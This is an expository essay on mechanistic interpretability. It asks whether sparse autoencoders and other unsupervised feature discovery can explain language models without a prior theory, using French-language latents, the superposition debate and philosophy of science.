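# Can unsupervised feature discovery explain AI models without a prior theory?

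## What would it mean to understand a model?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that nobody chose by hand. Engineers decide how the parts connect and what the program should get better at. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters, billions of them in a large language model, using a huge number of examples. The trained model may translate French or write code, but its makers usually cannot tell how it does so from the parameters, even though they can look up every one. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying what happens inside a trained network and relating it to what the network does.

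Unsupervised feature discovery is a family of methods for studying a network without deciding in advance what to look for. An algorithm searches records of the network's internal activity and returns thousands or millions of recurring patterns, which people or other models then try to label. The approach resembles the large surveys of modern biology, which measure every gene or protein at once, where an older study would have tested a guess about one. Both raise doubts about whether such a search can produce an explanation or only a very long list.

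### From activations to labelled latents

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers, often a few thousand long, called the activation. A neuron is a unit that contributes one number to such a list.

The obvious way to read an activation is one neuron at a time, and this sometimes works. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a single neuron that responds to French text in a model with 70 million parameters. Fixing that neuron at zero raised the model's prediction error on French sentences by 8% on average. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters and more than forty times as many neurons, fixing one French neuron at zero raised the error by only 0.2%.

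More often, a neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model is thought to represent, such as "this text is in French". A direction is a particular mix of neurons. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones, so a network can store many features with only slight interference, although each neuron then takes part in many of them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, because polysemantic neurons can arise even in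 a network with enough neurons to give every feature its own.

Dictionary learning searches for directions in a model's activations, whether or not they match individual neurons. Its most common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a small second network that learns to reconstruct each activation from a few directions chosen from a large set. Each direction in the set belongs to a unit called a latent. For each latent, a typical pipeline produces the direction, a record of how strongly the latent fires on each token, the passages where it fires most, and a short label that a language model writes after reading those passages.

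Many papers call the latent a "feature". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, object that this conflates two things philosophers distinguish. The vehicle is the internal item that carries information, and the content is what the information is about. A latent is at best a candidate vehicle, and the claim that the model uses it to represent French, for example, needs separate evidence.

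### One French latent, four grades of result

Suppose a dictionary contains a latent that fires on French text. Researchers may have only a label for it. They may be able to predict what it will do on new text. They may be able to control the model's output by intervening on it. Or they may know the mechanism, meaning how the latent works with other parts of the model to produce French, which would let them tell why the behaviour occurs and when it would fail. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar ordering, from information present in a network, to information the network uses, to the role of a component, to the organisation of those roles.

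Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compiled catalogue entries for ten languages. They ran the same sentences, in ten translations, through three open models and scored every latent for every language:

score = (mean activation on that language) − (average of its mean activations on the other nine)

The latents with the highest score for French are the "French" ones. In most languages a single latent stood well above the rest.

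Labels such as "French" are easy to give to latents and easy to get wrong. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) found that most of the latents that fire reliably on text in a given language fire just as reliably on strings of random tokens. Many of these seem to respond to things like punctuation and white space. After the researchers removed the latents that also fired on random tokens, usually fewer than five per language were left. The label "French" is also imprecise, because it can cover latents with quite different interpretations. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), written interpretations of French latents in the earlier layers mention verb endings and basic function words, while those from deeper layers mention phrase boundaries and the flow of conversation.

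A label is more credible when people can use it to predict what the latent will do on unfamiliar text. For example, a latent that detects French words should fire as usual on a French noun at the end of a Spanish sentence. Deng and colleagues tested this with sentences written by GPT-4o. The French latent fired much less on the noun than when the noun stood alone, while the Spanish latent fired more, so "French context" is a better label than "French word". The neuron in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* had the opposite problem, because it fired where its label implied it should not, on French names in text that was not French. The paper notes that checking the label properly would require defining what counts as French.

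Predicting when a latent fires is still not the same as predicting what the model will do, because a network can carry information that it never uses. To find out, researchers intervene. Deng and colleagues erased the latent's direction from the activation and let the model carry on:

x′ = x − d(d·x)

Here x is the activation and d is the latent's direction, scaled to length one. Erasing the top two French latents made the model much worse at predicting French text but barely affected its predictions of Japanese. In some layers, erasing both latents together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Erasing them also noticeably hurt predictions of Spanish in some layers, because the second "French" latent was also among the top two for Spanish in six layers of the model.

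Control can also mean steering the model to respond in a particular language. Wong and colleagues asked models to translate an English sentence without naming the target language. Instead, they added a vector built from a few language latents to the models' activations. Averaged over twelve target languages, including French, this method did better than the other steering methods they tried on a combined measure of using the right language and translating well.

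But an effect of this kind doesn't establish what the latent does. Hu and colleagues cite research on zebra finches as a warning. Suddenly silencing one song region in the brain disrupts singing at once, but birds with a permanent lesion there recover. The sudden silencing disrupts singing by upsetting downstream regions. Similarly, when an experimenter removes one component of a language model, later components partly compensate, so the measured effect combines that component's own role with the response of the rest of the model.

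Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) come closest to describing a mechanism for the French case in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, by giving it the same incomplete sentence in English, French and Chinese, which asked for the opposite of "small". They used a transcoder with 30 million latents. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates the computation inside layers, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations. By tracing how the latents affected one another, they found one group for smallness and one for oppositeness, both largely shared between the languages, and a separate group that tracked the language of the sentence.

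The researchers then swapped the parts one at a time. When they substituted another language's latents, the model gave the same answer in that language. When they substituted latents for "hot" from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot" in whichever language the sentence was in. Swapping "opposite" for "synonym" produced synonyms, but only at about four times the natural strength. These swaps are stronger evidence than an erasure because the diagram implied beforehand which aspect of the answer should change and which should stay the same.

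*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) offers part of an answer to when a model's control of its output language would fail. In the small models trained for the study on five languages, latents in the last layers drive the choice of output language, using information about the language from earlier layers. These latents are mostly inactive at the very start of a text, where the first words could still be French, English or German, so one would expect the models to control the output language poorly there. This is an inference from where the latents are inactive, and testing it directly would require counting errors.

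Both accounts are incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and one crucial step in the French circuit ran through the model's attention, which their method cannot analyze. Harrasse and colleagues could raise the rank of the right word in the new language, but usually needed further adjustments to get that exact word. Both teams also used transcoders, so the French example reaches the level of mechanism with a different tool from the one that produced the catalogue entry.

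### What counts as an explanation

Philosophers of science disagree about where along this path explanation begins. James Woodward ties it to intervention. On his account, one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second, provided the intervention affects the second only through the first. To explain something is to be able to answer questions about what would have happened had things been different. By that standard, the erasure experiments are already modestly explanatory. The condition on interventions is hard to meet, however, because erasing a direction that the model also uses for Spanish affects Spanish as well as French.

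Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued in 2000 that biologists explain a phenomenon by describing the entities and activities that produce it and how these are organised. On this view, if a model's French output depends on a French latent, that dependence would itself still need explaining. Williams and colleagues apply this view to neural networks and add that there is no single correct way to divide a network up. Mechanisms sit inside larger mechanisms, and which level is useful depends on what the researcher wants to do.

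Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead hold that a trained network contains its own explanation, the actual sequence of computations over its learned representations, and that a human account is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's. The two views are probably compatible up to a point, since an account can match a computation at a coarse or a fine grain. But if a decomposition is a tool, a bad dictionary is only unhelpful, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view implies that it can be false, because there is something definite for it to match.

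Henk de Regt argues that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. A theory is intelligible when they can use it, for instance to see roughly what will happen in a new situation without a full calculation. By this standard, a complete description can be too large to provide understanding. The full list of parameters determines everything a network will do, but nobody understands the network just by having the list, and thirty million labelled latents might not be much better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect compression closely with understanding, but they point out that a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand.

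### The case for mechanistic discovery

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, apply the mechanists' view to AI. They argue that most research on explainable AI proceeds by divide and conquer, supplying a different method for each situation, such as one that shows which parts of an input influenced a single decision. Even taken together, such results do not show how the system works as a whole, so they give little help in predicting what it will do in new conditions. Their example is the image model CLIP, which classifies an apple as a phone when someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on it. The discovery of neurons inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name explains why CLIP relied on the label, which highlighting the label as influential does not.

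They recommend the discovery practice of the life sciences: break a function into sub-functions, locate these in the system, manipulate them, and try to put the whole back together. Their main example is a group of neurons that detects curves in the image classifier InceptionV1, spread over five layers and about 50,000 parameters. The researchers who found these neurons began by making images that excited each one most and sorting the neurons into families. They then considered whether the neurons recognised only a few particular curved objects, and ruled this out with artificial stimuli. Finally, one of them set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, following the proposed design, and it responded much like the original.

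Kästner and Crook answer several objections, among them that neuroscience has not explained the brain this way after decades of trying. They reply that an experimenter has complete access to an artificial network and can perform any intervention on it with full precision. That seems right, but the promised payoff is less certain. Barez and colleagues point out that locating a mechanism, and even confirming it causally, does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour. The curve study is also weak support for unsupervised feature discovery, because the researchers were testing conjectures at nearly every step. Kästner and Crook mention dictionary learning as one notable method, but say that the coordinated reasoning around the methods sets mechanistic interpretability apart.

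### Three meanings of "theory"

Whether feature discovery can work without a prior theory depends on the kind of theory, and the French latent involved each kind to a different degree.

Background theory consists of the assumptions built into the instrument, data set or algorithm before the search starts. A sparse autoencoder relies on the assumptions that features are directions and that only a few are active at a time. Barez and colleagues regard the first assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. The method for scoring language latents relies on the assumption that translations of a sentence differ mainly in language. Hu and colleagues maintain that no measurement is free of background assumptions, so the question is how much those assumptions shape the catalogue.

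A local hypothesis is a specific guess about the thing under study, stated before anyone examines the data. Deng and colleagues used sparse autoencoders that were trained without any guess about French. But to pick out the French latents, they looked specifically for languages, using text already sorted by language. A search can thus be hypothesis-free at one stage and guided at the next. It is still unclear whether a guess is needed to find something, or only to recognise and test it afterwards.

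An explanatory theory is a general account from which we can derive particular findings and predict new ones. Harrasse and colleagues found language-specific latents mostly in the early and late layers and shared ones in the middle. The pattern held in twelve-layer models, including one trained without English, but not in a four-layer model. A theory would explain why training produces this arrangement and predict at what depth it should appear. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that interpretability research has mostly described the mechanisms in trained networks, with less work on why they form, and that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". The question is whether enough separate findings can add up to an explanatory theory, or whether someone has to propose the theory before the findings make sense.

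## How does dictionary learning work, and what does it assume?

The theory behind sparse autoencoders is older than language models. In 1996, two vision scientists, Bruno Olshausen and David Field, wanted to explain why cells in the first visual area of the mammalian brain respond to short edges at particular places and angles. They cut photographs of natural scenes into small patches and wrote a program to search for a set of basic patterns that could rebuild any patch by adding a few of them together. They didn't build edges into the program, but most of the patterns it found were short edges, much like the ones that excite the cells.

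Over the next two decades, researchers applied this method, known as sparse coding or dictionary learning, to other data, including the lists of numbers that earlier language software used to represent words. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied it to the activations of a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. Cunningham and colleagues independently developed much the same approach that year.

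Dictionary learning needs a more ambitious assumption for networks than for photographs. Olshausen and Field assumed something about the world, roughly that any small patch of a scene contains few edges. Bricken and colleagues had to assume that a network stores properties of text in a similar way, and they had less to check their results against. Physiologists had been recording from visual cells for decades before 1996, but nobody has an independent list of what a language model represents.

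### Recording the activations

Researchers first choose a model, a layer and text. Bricken and colleagues used a very small transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, and recorded 8 billion activations, each a list of 512 numbers.

The choice of layer and text limits what the dictionary can contain. A property that the model computes gradually over several layers may not show up clearly in any one of them. The text matters just as much, because training favors a latent only for reducing the average error over the recorded activations. If one sentence in a million is in Welsh, a Welsh latent would barely reduce that error, so the dictionary may well lack one even if the model translates Welsh competently.

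Dictionary learning also relies on the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model represents a property by shifting the activation along a fixed direction. The shift is larger when the property is stronger, and the shifts for different properties add together. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

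Bricken and colleagues also cite an apparent counterexample to the linear hypothesis that was later resolved. Li and colleagues trained a network on moves from the board game Othello and could not find directions for whether a square held a black or a white piece. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that the network did store the board along directions, but these encoded whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. This supports the linear hypothesis and is also a decent argument for searching without a guess, because guessing black and white led the earlier researchers to look for the wrong directions.

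### Training the autoencoder

The sparse autoencoder has two halves. An encoder turns an activation x into a list f, which gives the strength of each latent, and a decoder turns f back into an approximation of x:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

W is a table of adjustable numbers, and b and c are adjustable offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a latent is either off or on to some degree. Each d is the direction of one latent, with its length fixed at one. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

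loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The squared error measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active latents. The researcher sets its weight, λ. A higher λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise training could make the penalty arbitrarily small by shrinking every f and lengthening every d to compensate.

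The method is unsupervised in the sense that its loss uses no labels. The loss also doesn't depend on what the model does with the activation afterwards. Bricken and colleagues see this as an advantage, because each latent's effect on the model's output can then serve as a separate check. But it also means that training cannot favour a direction the model uses over one that only helps describe the activations more compactly.

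The researcher also picks the number of latents, n. Bricken and colleagues tried dictionaries from 512 latents up to 131,072, and mostly analysed one with 4,096, or eight for each of the 512 neurons. If the network stores more features than it has neurons, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, the dictionary needs more latents than neurons. But 512 neuron activations can determine the values of 4,096 latents only if nearly all of those values are zero, so the method depends on the sparsity assumption. The assumption is plausible for text, where most properties are absent most of the time. Few passages contain Korean, for example.

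Bricken and colleagues chose a sparse autoencoder over more powerful dictionary learning algorithms partly because a very strong algorithm might recover information that is present in the activations but that the network itself cannot extract. A sparse autoencoder resembles a layer of the network, so it should be able to extract roughly what the network can. This argument is sensible, but it means they used some theory about the model to choose their method before the search began.

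It is hard to tell during training whether the settings are right. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide them, like test error in ordinary machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory. Their view that more training data made the latents "sharper" and easier to interpret was a subjective judgement.

### Two features that always occur together

A small example shows how the penalty can decide what ends up in the dictionary. Imagine a network with only two neurons that stores two features along these directions:

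a = (1, 0)

b = (−0.5, 0.866)

Suppose the two features always occur together in the training text, each at strength 1. Then the only nonzero activation is their sum, x = (0.5, 0.866), which also has length 1.

One dictionary has a latent for a and a latent for b. Both fire at strength 1, so the total strength is 2. Another dictionary has a single latent that points along (0.5, 0.866) and fires at strength 1, so the total strength is 1. Both reconstructions are exact, so the squared error is zero in each case and the penalty alone selects the merged latent, however small λ is.

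The angle in the example keeps the arithmetic simple, but the result holds for other angles too. The penalty for the merged latent is the length of a + b, which is less than 2 unless a and b point the same way. For perpendicular directions it is about 1.41. Penalising the number of active latents rather than their strength also favours the merged latent, since it uses one latent instead of two.

Suppose a stands for French and b for legal language, and the two appear in the training text only together, in French contracts. The dictionary will have a latent for French contracts but none for French. If later layers use the two directions separately, for example one to choose vocabulary and the other to set tone, then the merged latent misdescribes how the network works. A researcher who relies on it will make wrong predictions about how the network processes a French text message.

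More varied text only partly prevents latents from merging concepts. If French and legal language also occur apart, the dictionary needs a latent for each. But if it has room for a third, the penalty favours keeping the merged latent too, because the penalty is then only 1 whether the text is French, legal, or both. The "French" latent would stay off whenever the text is a French contract. Someone who labelled it from the passages where it fires most strongly would see no sign of this gap.

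Dictionary learning relies on the sparsity assumption to choose a set of features, because the activations alone do not determine one. Experiments would have to show how often the assumption decides which features a real dictionary contains.

### Putting names to latents

Finally, a language model labels each latent based on the passages where that latent fires most strongly. OpenAI researchers introduced this kind of automatic labelling in 2023, using GPT-4 to explain each of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variation in firing for only 5,203 of those neurons, or about 1.7%.

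A low score like this has at least two possible causes. The neurons may have no coherent function, or the labeller may lack the concept needed to describe them. If a network relies on a distinction that people have never needed a word for, the labeller will probably offer the nearest familiar concept or no label, and the result will look the same as for a neuron with no coherent function. The labeller also works mainly from each neuron's strongest responses, which assumes that the weaker ones follow the same pattern.

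### What each design takes for granted

Researchers have changed the encoder many times since 2023, partly because the original penalty distorts the strengths. In the merged case above, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest when f = 1 − λ/2, so the latent always fires a little too weakly. Two popular alternatives for switching latents off are JumpReLU, which sets every value below a threshold to zero, and TopK, which keeps only the k largest values, for a k the researcher chooses, and sets the rest to zero.

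*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each of these designs builds in a different assumption about the geometry of concepts, so they are not just better and worse versions of the same method. With ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent fires everywhere on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others. With TopK, a latent fires when its activation is among the k largest, so the region where it fires is made up of wedges spreading out from a point. This suits concepts that differ in angle. But TopK activates the same number of latents for every input, which amounts to assuming that all concepts take up the same number of dimensions.

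| Design | Assumption about concepts | Concepts that no flat boundary separates | Concepts with differing numbers of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | A flat boundary separates each from the rest | Misses them | Can capture them |
| JumpReLU | A flat boundary separates each from the rest | Misses them | Can capture them |
| TopK | Angle separates them, and all have the same number of dimensions | Can capture them if they differ in angle | Misses them |

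Both kinds of difficult concept seem to exist in real networks. Some networks use the same direction for different things depending on how far the activation extends along it. A latent with a single flat boundary cannot isolate the middle of that range, because any boundary that includes the middle also includes everything farther along. Hindupur and colleagues also cite evidence that concepts differ in dimension, with truth taking up a single direction in some models and the days of the week taking up a plane.

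They then tested the designs, first on artificial data whose geometry they had chosen and later on activations from real models. The designs failed to recover concepts that broke their assumptions. The tests on artificial data are probably more convincing, because the researchers knew exactly what there was to find. They also built a new design, SpaDE, which allows for both difficulties, and it found concepts that the others had missed. They think that no single design will be best everywhere and that researchers should fit the design to the way a model arranges its concepts.

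This advice is hard to follow because researchers use the autoencoder in large part to learn how a model arranges its concepts. They can still make progress by trial and error, for instance by comparing what several designs find in the same activations. But much of the information then comes from disagreements between dictionaries, which a researcher with only one dictionary can't see.

### Circles, and things that are not features at all

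The days of the week are the best-known example of a feature that takes more than one direction to represent. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that several language models represent the seven days as points around a circle in a plane and use this circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

A sparse autoencoder can describe such a circle without showing that it is one. If the days sit at equal distances around a circle, the sparsity penalty is lowest when each day has its own latent pointing straight at it, which gives every activation a penalty of 1. Two perpendicular axes would also capture the plane, but any day between them would need both, for a penalty of up to 1.41. The dictionary will therefore list "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on as seven unrelated entries. The order is still present in the directions, because neighbouring days are only about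 51 degrees apart, but the labels don't show it. Engels and colleagues did use sparse autoencoders to find their circles, but they needed a further analysis to look for shapes, in which they grouped latents with similar directions and plotted what each group reconstructed.

Allowing features to be planes or curves as well as directions could repair the linear hypothesis, but Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised a more basic worry in the 2024 essay *The "strong" feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith accepts that models represent some properties as directions. The strong hypothesis is that such features and the connections between them account for more or less everything a network computes. There is much less evidence for this claim. Finding many good features doesn't establish it, because researchers could find the same features even if a great deal of the computation lay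 elsewhere.

An example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett shows what could be missing. A programmer says that a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark is true and helps predict the program's moves, but no line of the code contains such a rule. The habit results from everything else the program does. If a language model's tendency to flatter users arises in the same way, searching its activations for a flattery direction could find nothing, or could find a latent that detects flattery in text but has little to do with the model's own habit.

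### The dispute over superposition

Dictionary learning assumes that individual neurons are not worth interpreting one by one. The main reason is superposition, which was close to a consensus view for years. A mid-2024 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, described superposition as having been the field's most important open problem a year earlier.

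Nick Cammarata, who helped establish the idea of superposition, changed his mind about it in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the early evidence for superposition was misread and that a network's own neurons are the parts of it that people can understand. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis.

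The most famous evidence is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that fires for both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that the neuron also responds to the pointed faces of foxes, to flames and to the spreading jets of a fireboat, while round things have the opposite effect. The earlier mistake came from the way researchers used to study neurons, which was to generate an artificial image that excited a neuron as much as possible. Because the training pictures included so many cats and dogs, whiskers and fur appeared in these images whatever the neuron detected. Cammarata's newer method keeps the artificial image close to the path that real pictures take through the network.

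In another early case, a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car there for later use. Cammarata says that nothing later in the network uses that combination. It was the only circuit of its kind he ever saw, and he knows of no other published since.

The essay also reports new experiments on InceptionV1, whose last layer was notorious for having almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered coarser concepts rather than mixing unrelated things. For example, a single neuron covered many kinds of car.

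In one test 高 describes, Cammarata cut a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons had clear roles, though broader ones than before. One replaced ten former detectors for curves at different angles. If a network responds to a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated features together, these neurons should each have responded to a mix of unrelated features.

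This is good evidence against a simple version of superposition, in which crowding alone is enough to produce it. But rarity is also important in the theory, because features can share space with little interference when they seldom occur together. Curves and circles are in nearly every photograph, so they often occur together. Under the theory, packing should be greatest for rare features, such as Korean text or one particular film. Language models encounter many features like these, but these features have no obvious counterpart in an early layer of an image classifier. Repeating the test on a small language model would therefore be more informative.

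Cammarata has surveyed neurons in a language model but has no comparable experiment for language models. He counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's output separately and calls each a "pole". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of poles do a single main job, though many also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. By contrast, the typical neuron in the small model Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023 scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

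Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on judgement, such as how weak a response has to be before he ignores it. He also shows how a labelling tool can make a neuron look messier than it is. A neuron for the Titanic appeared to have some unrelated functions, but in many of those cases it was signalling that the next word would be "boat". The labels didn't show this because the tool used only the preceding text.

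Investigators can also make the opposite error and see a connection where there is none. Cammarata explains most of the remaining oddities by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect new things during training that are related to what it already detects. A neuron that began by detecting "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but with enough steps one could connect almost anything to anything. A useful control would be to test how often the same investigators, with the same effort, could find an explanation of this kind for random mixtures of neurons. The claim is stronger where Cammarata has followed a neuron through training and seen the new detections appear in order, because the explanation then has to account for that order too.

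### Several jobs for one neuron, or several features for one space

Part of the argument is over terminology. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, superposition is a claim about how many features the whole activation space holds. Polysemanticity describes single neurons, so a neuron that responds to several features doesn't prove superposition.

Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with a single neuron that is either on or off. Each text has exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and each feature calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network gets A right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The network therefore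 predicts better when its neuron fires for two features, even though no features are in superposition.

The example would be closer to what Cammarata describes if A and B called for the same next word. A neuron that fired for both would then bring the loss down to ½ ln 2, about 0.35. So a network that is short of neurons does best by grouping things that have similar consequences, which would look like a coarser concept. It may still group unrelated things when no related partner is available. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It is hard to think of a coarser concept that covers all four, though people also used to find it hard to think of one that covers cats and cars.

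Some researchers were delighted by the essay, but others were sceptical. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes replies from three sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the big picture. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), from IBTimes UK, reports that Nanda also thinks the essay stretches the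 word "readable" too far.

"Hunch" seems too harsh a word for the work on image models, where Cammarata retrained networks and got results that the standard view did not lead anyone to expect. The word is fairer for the claims about language models, for which he and his colleagues have promised technical results. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% probably measure different things, though they sound contradictory. Someone can know what nearly every neuron responds to and still have little idea how the neurons work together to produce an answer, much as someone can label every latent in a dictionary without knowing the mechanism. Cammarata himself has said that some readers took the claims too far.

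### If the neurons are readable after all

If Cammarata is right about neurons in large language models, the original argument for sparse autoencoders, that nobody could read a network without untangling it first, would no longer hold. 高 also reports a more damaging finding, that a sparse autoencoder's latents responded to a range of inputs several times broader than the original neurons did. If that holds generally, sparse autoencoders have been making networks harder to read.

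But several neurons can share a job, even if each has only that one job. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, switching off a French neuron in the larger of the two models barely affected that model's predictions of French, presumably because many other neurons helped. Even if each of those neurons were perfectly readable, a researcher who wanted to remove French from the model would still need to know the combination of neurons involved. Dictionary learning searches for such combinations. Cammarata agrees that how much these combinations matter is an open question.

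Some parts of a transformer also have no neurons to read. Researchers often train sparse autoencoders on one of these, the residual stream, which is a running total to which each layer adds its output. In Qwen3-32B this total is a list of about 5,000 numbers, and more than a million neurons write to it. If even one neuron in a hundred has a distinct job and adds its own distinct signal, the stream has to carry more features than it has dimensions, which is superposition in the strict sense. Very clean neurons would therefore be a reason to expect superposition in the residual stream. One could try to read the stream by working out which neurons had written to it, and this might be better than using a dictionary, but the features would still be in superposition.

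Dictionary learning would still have a more modest rationale if superposition turned out to be false. Bricken and colleagues deliberately left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. A convenient description only has to help people find things in the model and predict what will happen when they intervene, and a dictionary might do that for activations of any kind. But researchers who relied on this rationale could no longer present the latents as the model's own parts.

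Reading neurons directly is also an unsupervised search with its own background theory. It needs no sparsity penalty or choice of dictionary size, but it still depends on the text and the labeller, and it adds the assumption that the neuron is the right unit of description. It also relies more on the labeller's interpretation. For example, if a neuron fires on foxes, flames and the fronts of cars, a labeller will see a single function only if they think of V shapes.

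## Can science start from data alone?

In *Novum Organum* (1620), the English philosopher Francis Bacon made the best-known early case for collecting facts before forming theories. He thought preconceptions distort what people see, and compared the human understanding to an uneven mirror that mixes its own nature with the nature of the things it reflects. He proposed a fixed procedure that would leave less room for prior opinion.

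His main example was heat. He made one table of cases where heat is present, such as sunlight, flame and quicklime sprinkled with water, a second of similar cases without heat, such as moonlight, and a third of cases where heat varies in degree, as when animals grow hotter with exercise. He then ruled out every property that did not fit the tables. Moonlight is bright but not warm, so brightness could not be the nature of heat. He concluded, provisionally, that heat is a restless motion of the small parts of bodies, which is not far from the modern view.

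The tables relied on more theory than Bacon's description of the method suggests. His list of hot things included herbs that burn the tongue. A modern physicist would leave them out, but only because of a theory about what heat is. Bacon also thought collecting facts was not enough. He compared people who only collect facts to ants and people who only reason to spiders, and preferred the bee, which gathers material and then transforms it.

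### Which facts, and sorted how?

Carl Hempel's *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966) contains the standard argument against starting from facts alone. One of Hempel's examples is Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna in the 1840s, who wanted to know why childbed fever killed more women in one maternity ward than in the ward next door (11.4% against 2.7% in 1846).

Nobody could collect all the facts about the wards, so an investigator has to choose the relevant ones. Hempel argued that this choice requires a guess about the answer as well as a problem. One guess was that a priest terrified the patients by walking through the ward behind an attendant with a bell, which made his route relevant. Whether the doctors washed their hands became relevant only under the correct guess, that they were carrying something from the dissecting room. Sorting the patients raises the same difficulty, since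 Semmelweis could have grouped them by age, address or diet and learned nothing about the fever.

The argument is weaker when facts of one kind are finite and easy to collect. A biologist can now measure every gene in a sample, and a researcher can record every neuron in a layer of a network, without guessing which one matters. But they still need a reason to measure genes or neurons rather than something else. A complete survey of the Viennese patients' genes would have missed the cause of their illness, because it was on the doctors' hands.

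Hempel also argued that no mechanical procedure leads from data to theory, because theories usually contain terms that do not appear in the data. For example, we can measure a gas's pressure and volume, but the theory that explains them refers to molecules. Dictionary learning does add new terms in a sense, since nobody measures a latent directly. But researchers choose the form of every latent in advance, so the algorithm cannot produce a new kind of thing.

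Karl Popper made a similar point by telling a class of physics students in Vienna to observe carefully and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. Popper concluded that observation needs a task, an interest or a problem. This is a weaker requirement than Hempel's, because someone can have a problem without a guess about the answer.

Norwood Russell Hanson argued in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) that what people see depends on what they already believe. He imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Tycho, who thought the Sun circled the Earth, sees the Sun rise, while Kepler sees the horizon turn to reveal it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* extends the point to instruments. Anyone who uses a thermometer relies on claims about how it works, even without thinking about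 them, and if those claims are false, the readings may be worthless.

Readings can depend on a theory without being biased toward a particular conclusion. A mercury thermometer depends on a theory of how mercury expands, but that theory doesn't determine whether a given patient has a fever. Hanson's argument therefore shows that observation requires background theory, but doesn't settle whether it also requires a local hypothesis.

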